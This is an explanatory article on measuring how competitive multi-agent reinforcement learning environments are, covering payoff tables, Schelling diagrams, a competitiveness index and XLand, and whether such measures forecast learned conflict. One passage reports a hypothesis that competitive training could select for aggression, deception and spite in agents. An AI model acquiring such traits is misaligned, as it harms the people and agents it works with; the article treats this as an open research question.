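# Measuring how competitive a multi-agent training environment is, and whether the measure predicts learned conflict

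## What is measured and what it is meant to predict

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI agents in one environment, where each agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it collects. The environment's designer writes the rules and decides which events earn each agent a reward. Rewards can be opposed, as in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. They can also be shared, as when two robots carry a box together and both earn a point when it arrives. Many environments fall between these, like a lake fished by two crews who each want the larger catch but don't want to empty the lake.

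Researchers have devised several measures that place an environment on this range, including its distance from a zero-sum game and the amount of reward sharing that would remove the conflict in it. The practical question is whether such a measure, calculated from an environment's rules and rewards before any training, can predict how much learned conflict to expect. Learned conflict means aggression, exploitation or failure to cooperate that agents acquire in training.

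### Games and their payoffs

A normal-form game is a table that gives every player's payoff for every combination of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player has three strategies, so the table has nine cells. Each cell holds both players' payoffs, which are +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 each for a draw.

The prisoner's dilemma needs only four cells. Two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

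| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. In the story, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. In the documentation of Axelrod, a software library for running tournaments of the game, each prisoner's payoff is five minus their sentence in years. Two silent prisoners serve two years each and score 3, while two who confess serve four years each and score 1. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and scores 5, and the silent partner serves five years and scores 0. The usual letters for these payoffs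 are T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for sucker (0).

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the table, if Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting either way, and so does Column, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1 each, even though both would earn 3 if they cooperated. An equilibrium can also involve chance. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random with probability one third.

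In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a common-interest game all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of two agents who each pick A or B and earn 10 each if they match and nothing otherwise. The prisoner's dilemma fits neither class. The payoffs in its four outcomes add up to 6, 5, 5 and 2. Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, but they disagree about which of them should be the lone defector. It is therefore a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

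Terms for these settings vary between authors. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses "cooperative", "competitive" and "mixed". Albrecht and colleagues use "general-sum" for a game with no restriction on how the payoffs relate, so a game with that label may involve no conflict.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player can gain by an act that leaves the group worse off. In the table above, Row gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and costs that partner 3. Against a defector, Row gains 1 and costs the partner 4. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, test for a dilemma with a short list of inequalities:

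- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 > 1);
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator (3 > 0);
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 > 5);
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both (5 > 3 and 1 > 0).

Players have both motives to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but only fear in the stag hunt. In the version of the stag hunt that Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators earn 4 each, a lone defector earns 3, a lone cooperator earns 0 and two defectors earn 1 each. A player whose partner is certain to cooperate therefore has no reason to defect.

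Few training environments are single payoff tables. A Markov game runs over many steps, and the players' actions change a shared state and bring rewards. Leibo and colleagues built one called Gathering, in which two players move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. Collected apples grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. Hitting the rival earns no points, but a player still has a motive to shoot, because an absent rival collects no apples. The conflict comes from the rules and the rewards together, so a measure based only on single-step rewards will miss it.

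In Gathering, cooperation and defection describe a whole policy rather than a single action. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Anyone who wants to apply the inequalities must first decide which policies count as cooperation and which as defection.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent changes its policy to increase the total reward it expects to collect. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used a default γ of 0.99, so a reward of 1 that was 100 steps away counted as about 0.37.

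Independent learners each maximise their own reward and treat other agents as part of the environment. Suppose one plays single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner who, early in training, cooperates at random half the time. Cooperating earns the learner 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, and defecting earns it 5 or 1, an average of 3. It therefore shifts towards defection without any notion of a partner or of harm. The partner is learning too, so these averages change, falling to 0 and 1 if the partner stops cooperating altogether. Because the averages change, the learning algorithms lose the convergence guarantees they have when a single agent learns alone.

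*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. The textbook example is a backgammon program that improves by playing against itself. Albrecht and colleagues note that the term is also used more loosely, for training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm but may learn different policies. Neither sense implies a zero-sum game, since two copies of one agent can play the prisoner's dilemma or a game in which they always receive the same reward.

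### Environment, conduct and disposition

"Competitive" can describe an environment, behaviour or an agent, and readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another. A defector's gain of 2 against a cooperator is a property of the environment and is fixed before anyone plays. If a pair of trained agents defects in nine rounds out of ten, that describes their behaviour in that environment. An agent's disposition carries over to other environments. If one of those agents enters a stag hunt with a partner who reliably cooperates, and keeps defecting for a reward of 3 when cooperating would give it 4, the new game's rewards do not explain its behaviour.

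Even a very simple environment may not determine how its players behave. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. With discount factor γ, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to a player, while defecting at once is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 0.5 or more. With the same payoff table, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14 at γ = 0.9, but cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25 at γ = 0.2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every γ, so even patient players may end up there.

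Programs and learning agents show the same spread of outcomes. The computer tournament in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) showed how reciprocal strategies could become established among uncooperative ones and then persist. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners settle on cooperation, and finds that they can do so when they value the future over short-term temptation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor and the learning rate (how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates) determine whether the result is high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection. The discount factor could be counted as part of the environment, since Du and colleagues include it in their definition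 of a Markov game, but the learning rate belongs to the learner, so no measure computed from rules and rewards contains it.

An equilibrium calculation also can't safely replace running the learners. Albrecht and colleagues cite an analysis of an idealised form of independent Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma, these learners can behave chaotically, never settle, and earn more on average than they would at equilibrium.

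Agents may also bring dispositions into an environment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes put three language models from 2024 into the same repeated social dilemma. The experiment ran over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 started near 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%. The game was the same for all three, so the difference came from the models, but the experiment doesn't show what in their earlier training produced it.

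### Three predictions

A claim that a measure "predicts conflict" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in how much they assert.

The most modest prediction is that if one environment's rewards are changed so that the measure rises, and everything else stays the same, the agents will learn more conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, one might raise the temptation payoff from 5 to 5.9 and expect more defection. Raising it to 7 would create a different kind of game, because the pair would then earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) compares agents trained in a version of its environment that let them attack each other with agents trained in a version that gave them a shared reward. The agents stayed closer together in the cooperative version. The shared reward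 was probably also harder to learn from, since it gave each agent a noisier signal about its own actions. Even within one environment, changing the rewards can affect how well agents learn as well as what they learn to do, so an experimenter has to check whether apparent hostility is just poor learning, and vice versa.

A bolder prediction covers different environments. If a fishing game scores higher on the measure than a driving game, agents trained in the fishing game should show more conflict. But the games also differ in their maps, number of agents, length of play and available actions. Conflict is measured differently in each game too, and beam shots per minute and refusals to give way have no common unit. A measure could rank ten versions of one game perfectly and still fail to predict which of two different games produces more conflict.

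The most ambitious prediction is that an agent from a more competitive environment will be disposed to act with more hostility towards new partners, or under new rewards, than an agent from a milder one. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that competitive training could select for traits such as aggression, deception and spite, for instance where developers select systems on their performance relative to others. The prisoner's dilemma shows how such selection changes the incentives. If each player's reward is its own score minus the other's, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both become worth 0, while a lone defector gets +5 and its partner −5. The game is now zero-sum, so the players no longer have a common interest in cooperating.

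Hammond and colleagues list as "largely unanswered" whether agents trained this way become more prone to conflict, and whether the effect persists after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) or in tasks outside the original training. Evidence for the modest prediction does not answer these questions. An agent may defect in a harsh game only because defection earns more reward there, and stop once it no longer does.

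### Why opposed interests deserve the attention

Machine-learning research has paid disproportionate attention to opposed interests. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether they studied common interest, mixed motives or conflicting interest, and counted how often other papers cited each kind. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interest, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that keywords are a rough proxy. The count also describes the field only as of 2020, and it measures what researchers cited rather than which environments they trained agents in.

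The preference had a technical reason. Two-player zero-sum games are unusually tractable because a linear program can efficiently find an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees its user a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Such games are also rare. There are 144 two-player games in which each player has two strategies, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. This count does not show how often each game occurs in life, but Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

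Agents trained in contests may therefore be deployed mostly where cooperation is possible. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) predicts conflict where many agents with separate objectives want the same limited resource, and gives the example of agents for well-resourced users that keep taking the available appointment slots. The platform's operator can respond with allocation caps or priority queues. A measure that predicted this behavior would let the operator choose between those rules before the agents had learned to exploit either.

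## Turning an environment into a table of payoffs

Most measures of competitiveness start from a payoff table, and a training environment doesn't come with one, so someone has to run the environment many times and build the table from the results. A few measures work from the environment itself. For example, the count over game states for XLand, a large space of generated tasks, needs no policies.

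### The procedure

The standard method is empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace it to work from around 2001 on bidding and supply chains, where researchers had simulators but no formula for the payoffs. It has five steps:

1. Choose a few policies for each player. Each policy counts as a single strategy, which the player picks before the first step and keeps to the end.
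2. List every combination of those policies.
3. Run each combination for K episodes and record each player's return, meaning the total reward it collected.
4. Average each player's K returns and enter the averages in that combination's cell.
5. Treat the result as a normal-form game, and calculate its equilibria or any measure that takes a table.

Wellman and colleagues work through an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. Each strategy is to offer a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would be worth to the bidder. Over 10,000 simulations of each combination, each bidder earned an average of 51.5 when all three offered 0.3, and 22.0 when all three offered 0.7. A bidder who moved alone from 0.3 to 0.5 earned 44.2. Everyone offering 0.3 is therefore an equilibrium among these three strategies, but a bidder might still gain by offering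 0.2, which the table doesn't include.

The auction table has 27 cells, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten combinations of policies need simulating. In general, if n interchangeable players choose from the same m policies, there are (n + m − 1)!/(n!(m − 1)!) distinct combinations instead of m^n. Seven players and ten policies give 11,440 combinations instead of ten million, but simulating them still takes a lot of episodes.

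One shortcut is to let each player in a smaller table stand for several agents, but still take the payoffs from runs with the full number of agents. Wellman and colleagues report an analysis of financial markets that represented up to 216 agents by four or six players, with little error. Running the environment with fewer agents is riskier. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in Commons Harvest, where apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. A table built from runs with three agents would not have shown this problem.

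### Which policies to include

Random policies are the easiest choice because they need no training and an analyst can use the same ones in every environment, but they are bad at exploiting anything. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) followed agents through training in an earlier version of the harvesting game. At first the agents moved at random and left plenty of apples to regrow, and their total harvest was close to the highest they ever reached. From about episode 900, they had learned to collect so efficiently that they emptied the map, and at the low point they gathered less than half as much as when they had acted randomly. A payoff table built from random policies would not show this drop.

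Comparing a selfish policy with a team-rewarded one is more informative, because it shows what an agent gains from being trained on its own reward. For *SocialJax*, a suite of nine social-dilemma environments, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took their cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and their defectors from agents trained on their own rewards. But a team reward doesn't always produce the best cooperators. In Clean Up, seven agents eat apples that grow only while somebody cleans a nearby river. Agents with a fully common reward reached a mean return of 970, while agents that kept a larger share of their own rewards reached 1,780. The cooperators in the table for Clean Up were therefore probably not the best available.

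Researchers have also imposed the two roles more directly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, altered the environment so that some agents could not clean the river, or could not pick apples where few were left. This makes it clear who is defecting, but a restricted agent may play worse than one that learned the same role freely. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, prompted language models to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. This requires no training, but the result depends on how the model interprets the instruction. Leibo and colleagues proposed scoring policies on a behaviour, such as how often they fire the beam in Gathering, and setting two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperation, those above the higher one as defection, and those in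 between as neither.

Including snapshots saved during training gives the table a range of skill levels. Wellman and colleagues show a table of win rates among 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero. The snapshot from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones, so the last snapshot may not be the best choice.

Trained policies have a drawback for prediction, because the analyst must train agents before calculating a number meant to forecast the result of training. A table built from short training runs, scripted policies or prompted models can still be used to forecast a longer run, but one built from the finished agents already contains some of the behaviour to be predicted.

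### Returns, weights, scales and repeats

A cell can hold rewards per step or per episode. Rewards over a short span are enough when each exchange is independent of the others, as with points in Pong. In a harvesting game they hide the conflict, because whoever picks an apple gets 1 immediately, while the damage comes much later, when other apples fail to grow. Returns over a whole episode include that damage, but dividing them by the number of steps played can hide it again. In OpenHarvest, the harvesting game in OpenSocialJax, a round ends early once no apples remain, so a team that stripped the orchard in 50 steps would have a very high reward per step.

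Discounting can have the same effect. Leibo and colleagues define the cells by discounted returns, and at γ = 0.99 an apple collected at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one collected at the start. Discounted returns are closer to what the learners try to maximise, but undiscounted returns better reflect how well the group does. Both tables are worth building when they give different results.

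Any measure that averages over cells also needs a weight for each cell. Equal weights require no theory of how the agents will play, but they depend on the list of policies, since including two nearly identical selfish policies counts nearly the same behavior twice. They also depend on how the analyst counts combinations. If seven agents each choose between two policies, there are 128 combinations, or 8 if only the number of cooperators matters, so full cooperation gets a weight of either 1/128 or 1/8.

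The alternative is to give more weight to cells that the agents are likely to reach. Equilibrium frequencies are one option, but in the prisoner's dilemma they put all the weight on mutual defection, so the measure no longer reflects that cooperation was possible. Frequencies observed in training are more realistic, but they make the forecast circular. The safest default is probably to weight a short, deliberately varied list of policies equally, then repeat the calculation with other weights to see whether the answer changes.

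Scaling matters when the players' rewards are in different units. Suppose Row wins or loses 10 in rock-paper-scissors while Column wins or loses 1. Neither player has any reason to play differently than in the standard game, but the payoffs now add up to 9 or −9 whenever someone wins, so the game no longer meets the definition of zero-sum. Rescaling doesn't affect tests that compare a player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the greed and fear conditions this way for unequal players. Greed, for instance, requires T > R for each player separately.

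Measures that add or compare payoffs across players depend on the scale of those payoffs. Raw rewards are a reasonable choice when all players collect the same apples under the same rules. When their roles or units differ, dividing each player's payoffs by the gap between its highest and lowest payoffs in the table puts them on one scale, but it also makes a player with almost nothing at stake appear to have as much at stake as the others.

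The number of episodes averaged varies widely in published work. The auction table used 10,000 simulations per combination, and the SocialJax tables used 30 episodes. For each mix of roles in OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues ran three episodes of five rounds. Averaging more episodes reduces the noise from chance events within the game, but not the differences between training runs. In one seven-player environment, Willis and colleagues found an average total reward of 208 at one level of reward sharing, with a standard deviation of 231 across training runs. Running thousands of extra episodes with the agents from a single run would give a precise average for those agents, but little idea of what the next run would produce.

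### Schelling diagrams

A full table for seven players is hard to read. If the players are interchangeable and choose between just two policies, a Schelling diagram shows the same information in two curves. Let x be the number of *other* players who cooperate. C(x) and D(x) are a player's returns from cooperating and defecting, respectively. To draw the curves for N players, an analyst runs groups with each number of cooperators from 0 to N. In a group with k cooperators, the cooperators' average return is C(k − 1), because each has k − 1 other cooperators, and the defectors' average return is D(k), because each has k.

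For the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, the points are C(0) = 0, D(0) = 1, C(1) = 3 and D(1) = 5, so the defectors' curve is higher throughout. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives an example with six players who either paddle or flail. A player who joins three paddlers and two flailers earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing, so at x = 3 the player has an incentive to paddle.

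In this notation the conditions for a social dilemma become:

- C(N − 1) > D(0), so that everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so that cooperating with everyone beats cooperating alone;
- fear, meaning D(x) > C(x) when x is small, or greed, meaning D(x) > C(x) when x is large, or both.

Hughes and colleagues define R_c(i) as the cooperators' payoff when i players cooperate in total, then write fear and greed as R_d(i) > R_c(i). Under that definition, R_c(0) would be the cooperators' payoff when nobody cooperates. The inequalities make sense if i counts only the other cooperators, and anyone programming the test should count i that way.

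The SocialJax diagrams show both patterns. Harvest: Open, the version of Commons Harvest without inner walls, shows fear. A player whose six companions all cooperate does better by cooperating too. But if one of them defects, it takes the last apple in a patch, the patch never recovers, and the other players' returns fall severely. Restraint then mostly preserves apples for the defector, so the remaining players do better by defecting as well. In Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in two separate rooms, and it takes more than one defector to do the same damage.

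Clean Up shows greed, because an agent earns more by staying in the orchard and eating once enough others are cleaning. If everyone defects, each agent earns almost nothing, since no apples grow until at least three agents clean. Du and colleagues use the term "minimum viable coalition" for the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if everyone else defects, and note that a dilemma generally takes more coordination to resolve when this group is larger.

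The newer OpenSocialJax diagrams only partly match the earlier ones. With prompted language models, the cleaning game again showed greed without fear. In OpenHarvest, however, defecting gave a higher payoff however many of the others cooperated, so the game showed both greed and fear. OpenHarvest has five agents and hidden rules about which apples give the most reward, and its cooperators followed a prompt instead of a learned policy. These differences could explain the change, so the two diagrams do not show that one harvesting game is intrinsically harsher than the other.

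A Schelling diagram also lets an analyst compare the equilibrium with the best result for the group. Perolat and colleagues drew one for agents that used a beam to remove rivals for 25 steps and agents that did not. After 3,000 training episodes, beam users earned more than non-users however many agents used the beam, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it, although the group's average return was highest with seven non-users. Once there were more than five non-users, replacing a beam user with a non-user helped the remaining beam users and hurt the other non-users. After only 500 episodes, under the same rules but with less skilled agents, the same replacement lowered everybody else's returns.

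These diagrams assume that only the number of cooperators matters. A player who is faster than the rest or starts closer to the apples needs separate curves.

### How a table can mislead

The most serious error is to leave out the policy that causes the trouble. Suppose two agents share an orchard and an analyst tests two policies. Wander moves at random. Graze walks to the nearest apple but always leaves a few in each patch. The average returns, with the row player's first, are:

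| | Wander | Graze |
|---|---|---|
| Wander | 4, 4 | 3, 10 |
| Graze | 10, 3 | 9, 9 |

Graze is the better choice against either policy, since 10 beats 4 and 9 beats 3. The only equilibrium is for both agents to graze, which also gives the highest total, 18. By this table the environment is harmless. Now the analyst adds Strip, which takes every apple it can reach:

| | Wander | Graze | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
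| Wander | 4, 4 | 3, 10 | 1, 11 |
| Graze | 10, 3 | 9, 9 | 2, 12 |
| Strip | 11, 1 | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

The orchard is the same in both tables, but Strip is now the best reply to every strategy, and the only equilibrium gives each player 5. Graze and Strip form a prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, R = 9, P = 5 and S = 2. These payoffs satisfy all the inequalities, including 2R > T + S (18 > 14), and produce both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S).

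An analyst can check for this error by freezing the policies at the table's equilibrium, training a new agent against them, and seeing whether it earns more than the equilibrium payoff. In the orchard, an agent trained against Graze could earn a reward of up to 3 by learning to strip. If the new agent earns more, the analyst adds it to the table and repeats the process. PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which Wellman and colleagues describe as one of the most popular approaches today, automates this loop. If the new agent doesn't earn more, the evidence is weaker, because the learning algorithm may have missed a better policy.

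Including a selfish policy doesn't help if that policy is incompetent. In the SocialJax game Coins, each of two players earns 1 for any coin it picks up, and its partner loses 2 if the coin was in the partner's colour. The taker loses nothing by taking the partner's coins, so by the rules a capable defector should earn more than a cooperator when its partner cooperates, which would be greed. Guo and colleagues nevertheless report fear for Coins, and find that cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator. The most likely explanation is that their defectors collected coins less efficiently. A useful precaution is to let each policy play alone and compare how many apples or coins each collects before interpreting their payoffs when they play together.

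Noise can also create or conceal a dilemma. In the orchard, the temptation to strip against a grazer is 12 − 9 = 3. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 6, and each cell averages ten episodes, the standard error of that difference is 6 × √(2/10), or about 2.7. About one such table in eight would show no temptation. With 32 episodes per cell, the standard error falls to 1.5, half the temptation. Larger tables need more care because the analyst searches many cells for a profitable deviation, and the largest apparent gain is often partly due to noise.

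Even an accurate table leaves out the fact that agents have to learn how to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues built tables for Gathering and for Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves hunt a prey and both earn a reward if they are close to it when it is caught. Both tables were prisoner's dilemmas, yet the same change to the experiment encouraged cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack. Cooperating in Wolfpack means hunting together, which takes different skills from leaving a rival alone in Gathering.

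## Measuring distance from a zero-sum game

An analyst who has a game's payoff table can measure how close the game is to zero-sum. In *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) split any game into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Their competitiveness index (CCI) is the share of the variation in payoffs that lies in the zero-sum part, so it is 0 for a common-interest game and 1 for a zero-sum game. An earlier index, from Rossi's *Measuring Conflict and Power in Strategic Settings* (2009), is also 0 for common-interest games, but it reaches its maximum of 1 on a class of games that Rossi named "full conflict".

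### Calculating the index

Let π_i(s) be player i's payoff in cell s of a table with N players. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each player's mean payoff over all cells from each of its payoffs. Call the result d_i(s).
2. In each cell, average these results across the players: c(s) = Σ_j d_j(s)/N. This is the common-interest part, in which every player receives c(s).
3. Subtract that average from each player's result: z_i(s) = d_i(s) − c(s). This is the zero-sum part, because the z_i add up to zero in every cell.
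4. Divide the squared variation in the zero-sum part by the total squared variation, summing over all players and cells: CCI = Σ z_i(s)² / Σ d_i(s)².

The zero-sum part adds nothing to the total payoff in a cell, so that total determines c(s) and the split is unique. The squared variations of the two parts add up exactly to the total squared variation, so the result is a true share. Without the first step, a fixed payment to one player would count as conflict even though it changes nobody's choices.

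For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player's mean is 2.25, and the split looks like this (Row's number first):

| | Payoffs | Minus the mean | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | −2.25, 2.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 2.75, −2.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5, −2.5 |
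| Both defect | 1, 1 | −1.25, −1.25 | −1.25, −1.25 | 0, 0 |

The squared entries in the last column add up to 25, and those in the "minus the mean" column to 29.5. The index is 25/29.5, or about 0.85 (own calculation). Most of the variation in this game's payoffs comes from who exploits whom, and only a little from how well the pair does overall.

With two players, the zero-sum part is half the difference between their payoffs, so the formula becomes

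CCI = Σ(d_1 − d_2)² / [2(Σd_1² + Σd_2²)].

Expanding the square gives 1/2 − Σd_1d_2/(Σd_1² + Σd_2²). If both players' payoffs have the same variance, as they do when the players' roles are symmetric, this equals (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their payoffs across the cells. The index then contains the same information as ρ. In the prisoner's dilemma ρ is about −0.69, which again gives 0.85.

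With N players and equal variances, the same algebra gives (N − 1)(1 − ρ̄)/N, where ρ̄ is the average correlation over all pairs of players (own calculation). If no player's choices affect anyone else, all the correlations are zero, and the index is 0.5 for two players, 0.86 for seven and 0.9 for ten. A value of 0.86 therefore suggests a good deal of conflict in a two-player game but none in a seven-player one. Random noise in the payoff estimates also pulls the index towards (N − 1)/N. Anyone comparing environments with different numbers of players should report ρ̄ as well.

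The index also depends on how payoffs are scaled and how cells are weighted. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number leaves it unchanged, but multiplying only one player's payoffs can change it. In the rock-paper-scissors game where Row's stakes are ten times Column's, the index is 121/202, or about 0.60, instead of 1. Demuynck and colleagues allow any weighting of the cells in their general version. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma independently defects nine times out of ten, weighting the cells by how often they occur lowers the index from 0.85 to 0.76. If both always defect, the payoffs don't vary and the index is undefined (own calculations).

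The choice of policies has a larger effect. In the orchard example from the previous section, the table with only Wander and Graze has an index of 0.66, and adding Strip raises it to 0.89 (own calculations). The index should rise when Strip is added, and it does, but even the harmless table is closer to zero-sum than to common interest.

### The same split with side payments

Kalai and Kalai had used the same split to define the coco (cooperative-competitive) value, which is what each player should receive if the two can make binding agreements and pay each other. The players choose the cell with the highest total payoff and first divide that total equally. The player with the stronger position in the zero-sum part then receives from the other what it would win if both played that part optimally.

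Demuynck and colleagues compare the two measures on three games with the same coco value. Game I is Kalai and Kalai's example of two hot dog vendors.

| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 20, 40 | 10, 60 | 350, −150 |
| Row A, Column B | 40, 200 | 95, 145 | −180, 420 |
| Row B, Column A | 100, 80 | 40, 90 | −220, 380 |
| Both choose B | 50, 100 | 15, 65 | 350, −150 |
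| Coco value | 95, 145 | 95, 145 | 95, 145 |
| CCI | 0.514 | 0 | 0.997 |

In each game, the total payoff is highest, at 240, when Row chooses A and Column chooses B, so an equal division gives each player 120. Row's value in the zero-sum part is −25, which leaves Row with 95 and Column with 145. In the vendors' game, that outcome gives Row only 40, so Column must give Row another 55.

Without that payment, the players' incentives differ greatly across the three games. In Game I, Row earns more from B whatever Column does, and in the only equilibrium both choose B, for a total payoff of 150. In Game II, Column always gets exactly 50 more than Row, so the players rank the outcomes identically and have no reason to move away from the best one. In Game III, Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. Few training environments let agents make binding agreements or transfer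 reward, so the index is the more relevant measure for most of them.

### XLand's count over game states

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) measures the competitiveness of games without a payoff table. Its environment space, XLand, pairs generated 3D worlds with games for two or three players. Each player's goal combines simple statements, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere", and the player receives a reward of 1 at every step when its goal is satisfied.

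To calculate competitiveness, an analyst takes the possible combinations of true and false statements that reward at least one player and finds the share that don't reward every player. Competitiveness is 0 if both players are rewarded when the yellow pyramid is near the yellow sphere, and 1 in hide and seek, where one player is rewarded for seeing the other and the other for staying unseen.

One of the paper's simplest examples shows the limits of this definition. One player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid. There are four combinations of these goals being met or not, and three of them reward at least one player. Only one player is rewarded in two of those three, so competitiveness is 2/3, even though neither player's success prevents the other's. The measure depends on how often the players are rewarded separately, whether or not one player's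 gain causes the other's loss. The CCI for the same four states is 0.5, its value for two players who do not affect each other (own calculation).

The count qualifies as a forecast, but it gives every combination of statements the same weight, whether agents will spend most of an episode in it or almost never reach it. It also depends only on the players' goals. In XLand, the players' equipment is part of the world, which is separate from their goals. Some players carry a gadget that can remove another player for three seconds, while others carry one that only freezes objects. Swapping one gadget for the other changes how much the players can hurt each other but does not change the measured competitiveness.

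DeepMind used the measure to describe and balance games, and did not test whether it predicts how agents behave. Stooke and colleagues grouped their evaluation games by competitiveness and balance, and drew equal numbers from each group. They also tracked the training tasks. A program chose these by keeping tasks where an agent clearly outperformed random play but had not yet mastered the task. From the third of five generations of agents onwards, the program selected more competitive games, although competitiveness was not one of its criteria. The final agent's scores, relative to the best scores available from earlier agents, were higher on the more competitive games. These scores measure skill and don't show whether the agent was needlessly aggressive, since an agent can score well in a competitive game either way.

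The paper does include two tests of how agents behave towards each other. Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of the fifth generation during training and played every pairing in 1,000 worlds. In one test, an agent could use either of two equally distant spheres, and the other player wanted only one of them. Later snapshots increasingly chose the uncontested sphere when playing against copies of themselves, even though this did not raise their average return. In the other test, a version of Chicken, later snapshots cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated weaker, earlier snapshots more often.

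Both tests used a fixed game and varied the amount of training. The agents' training had moved towards more competitive games over the generations, so greater exposure to competition did not prevent them from learning to avoid conflict. But they had also met stronger opponents and had more practice, and the tests cannot separate these influences. Testing the measure would have required training one group of agents on games with low competitiveness and another on games with high competitiveness.

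### What people do in games with different values

Demuynck and colleagues report that people behave more cooperatively in experimental games with lower index values. The most data come from prisoner's dilemmas, which Friederike Mengel's 2018 meta-analysis describes with three ratios. RISK, or (P − S)/P, is the proportional loss from cooperating with a defector. TEMPT, or (T − R)/T, measures the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and EFF, or (R − P)/R, measures the gain from mutual cooperation. Demuynck and colleagues found that in Mengel's data, the index correlated at 0.64 with RISK, −0.32 with EFF and −0.01 with TEMPT.

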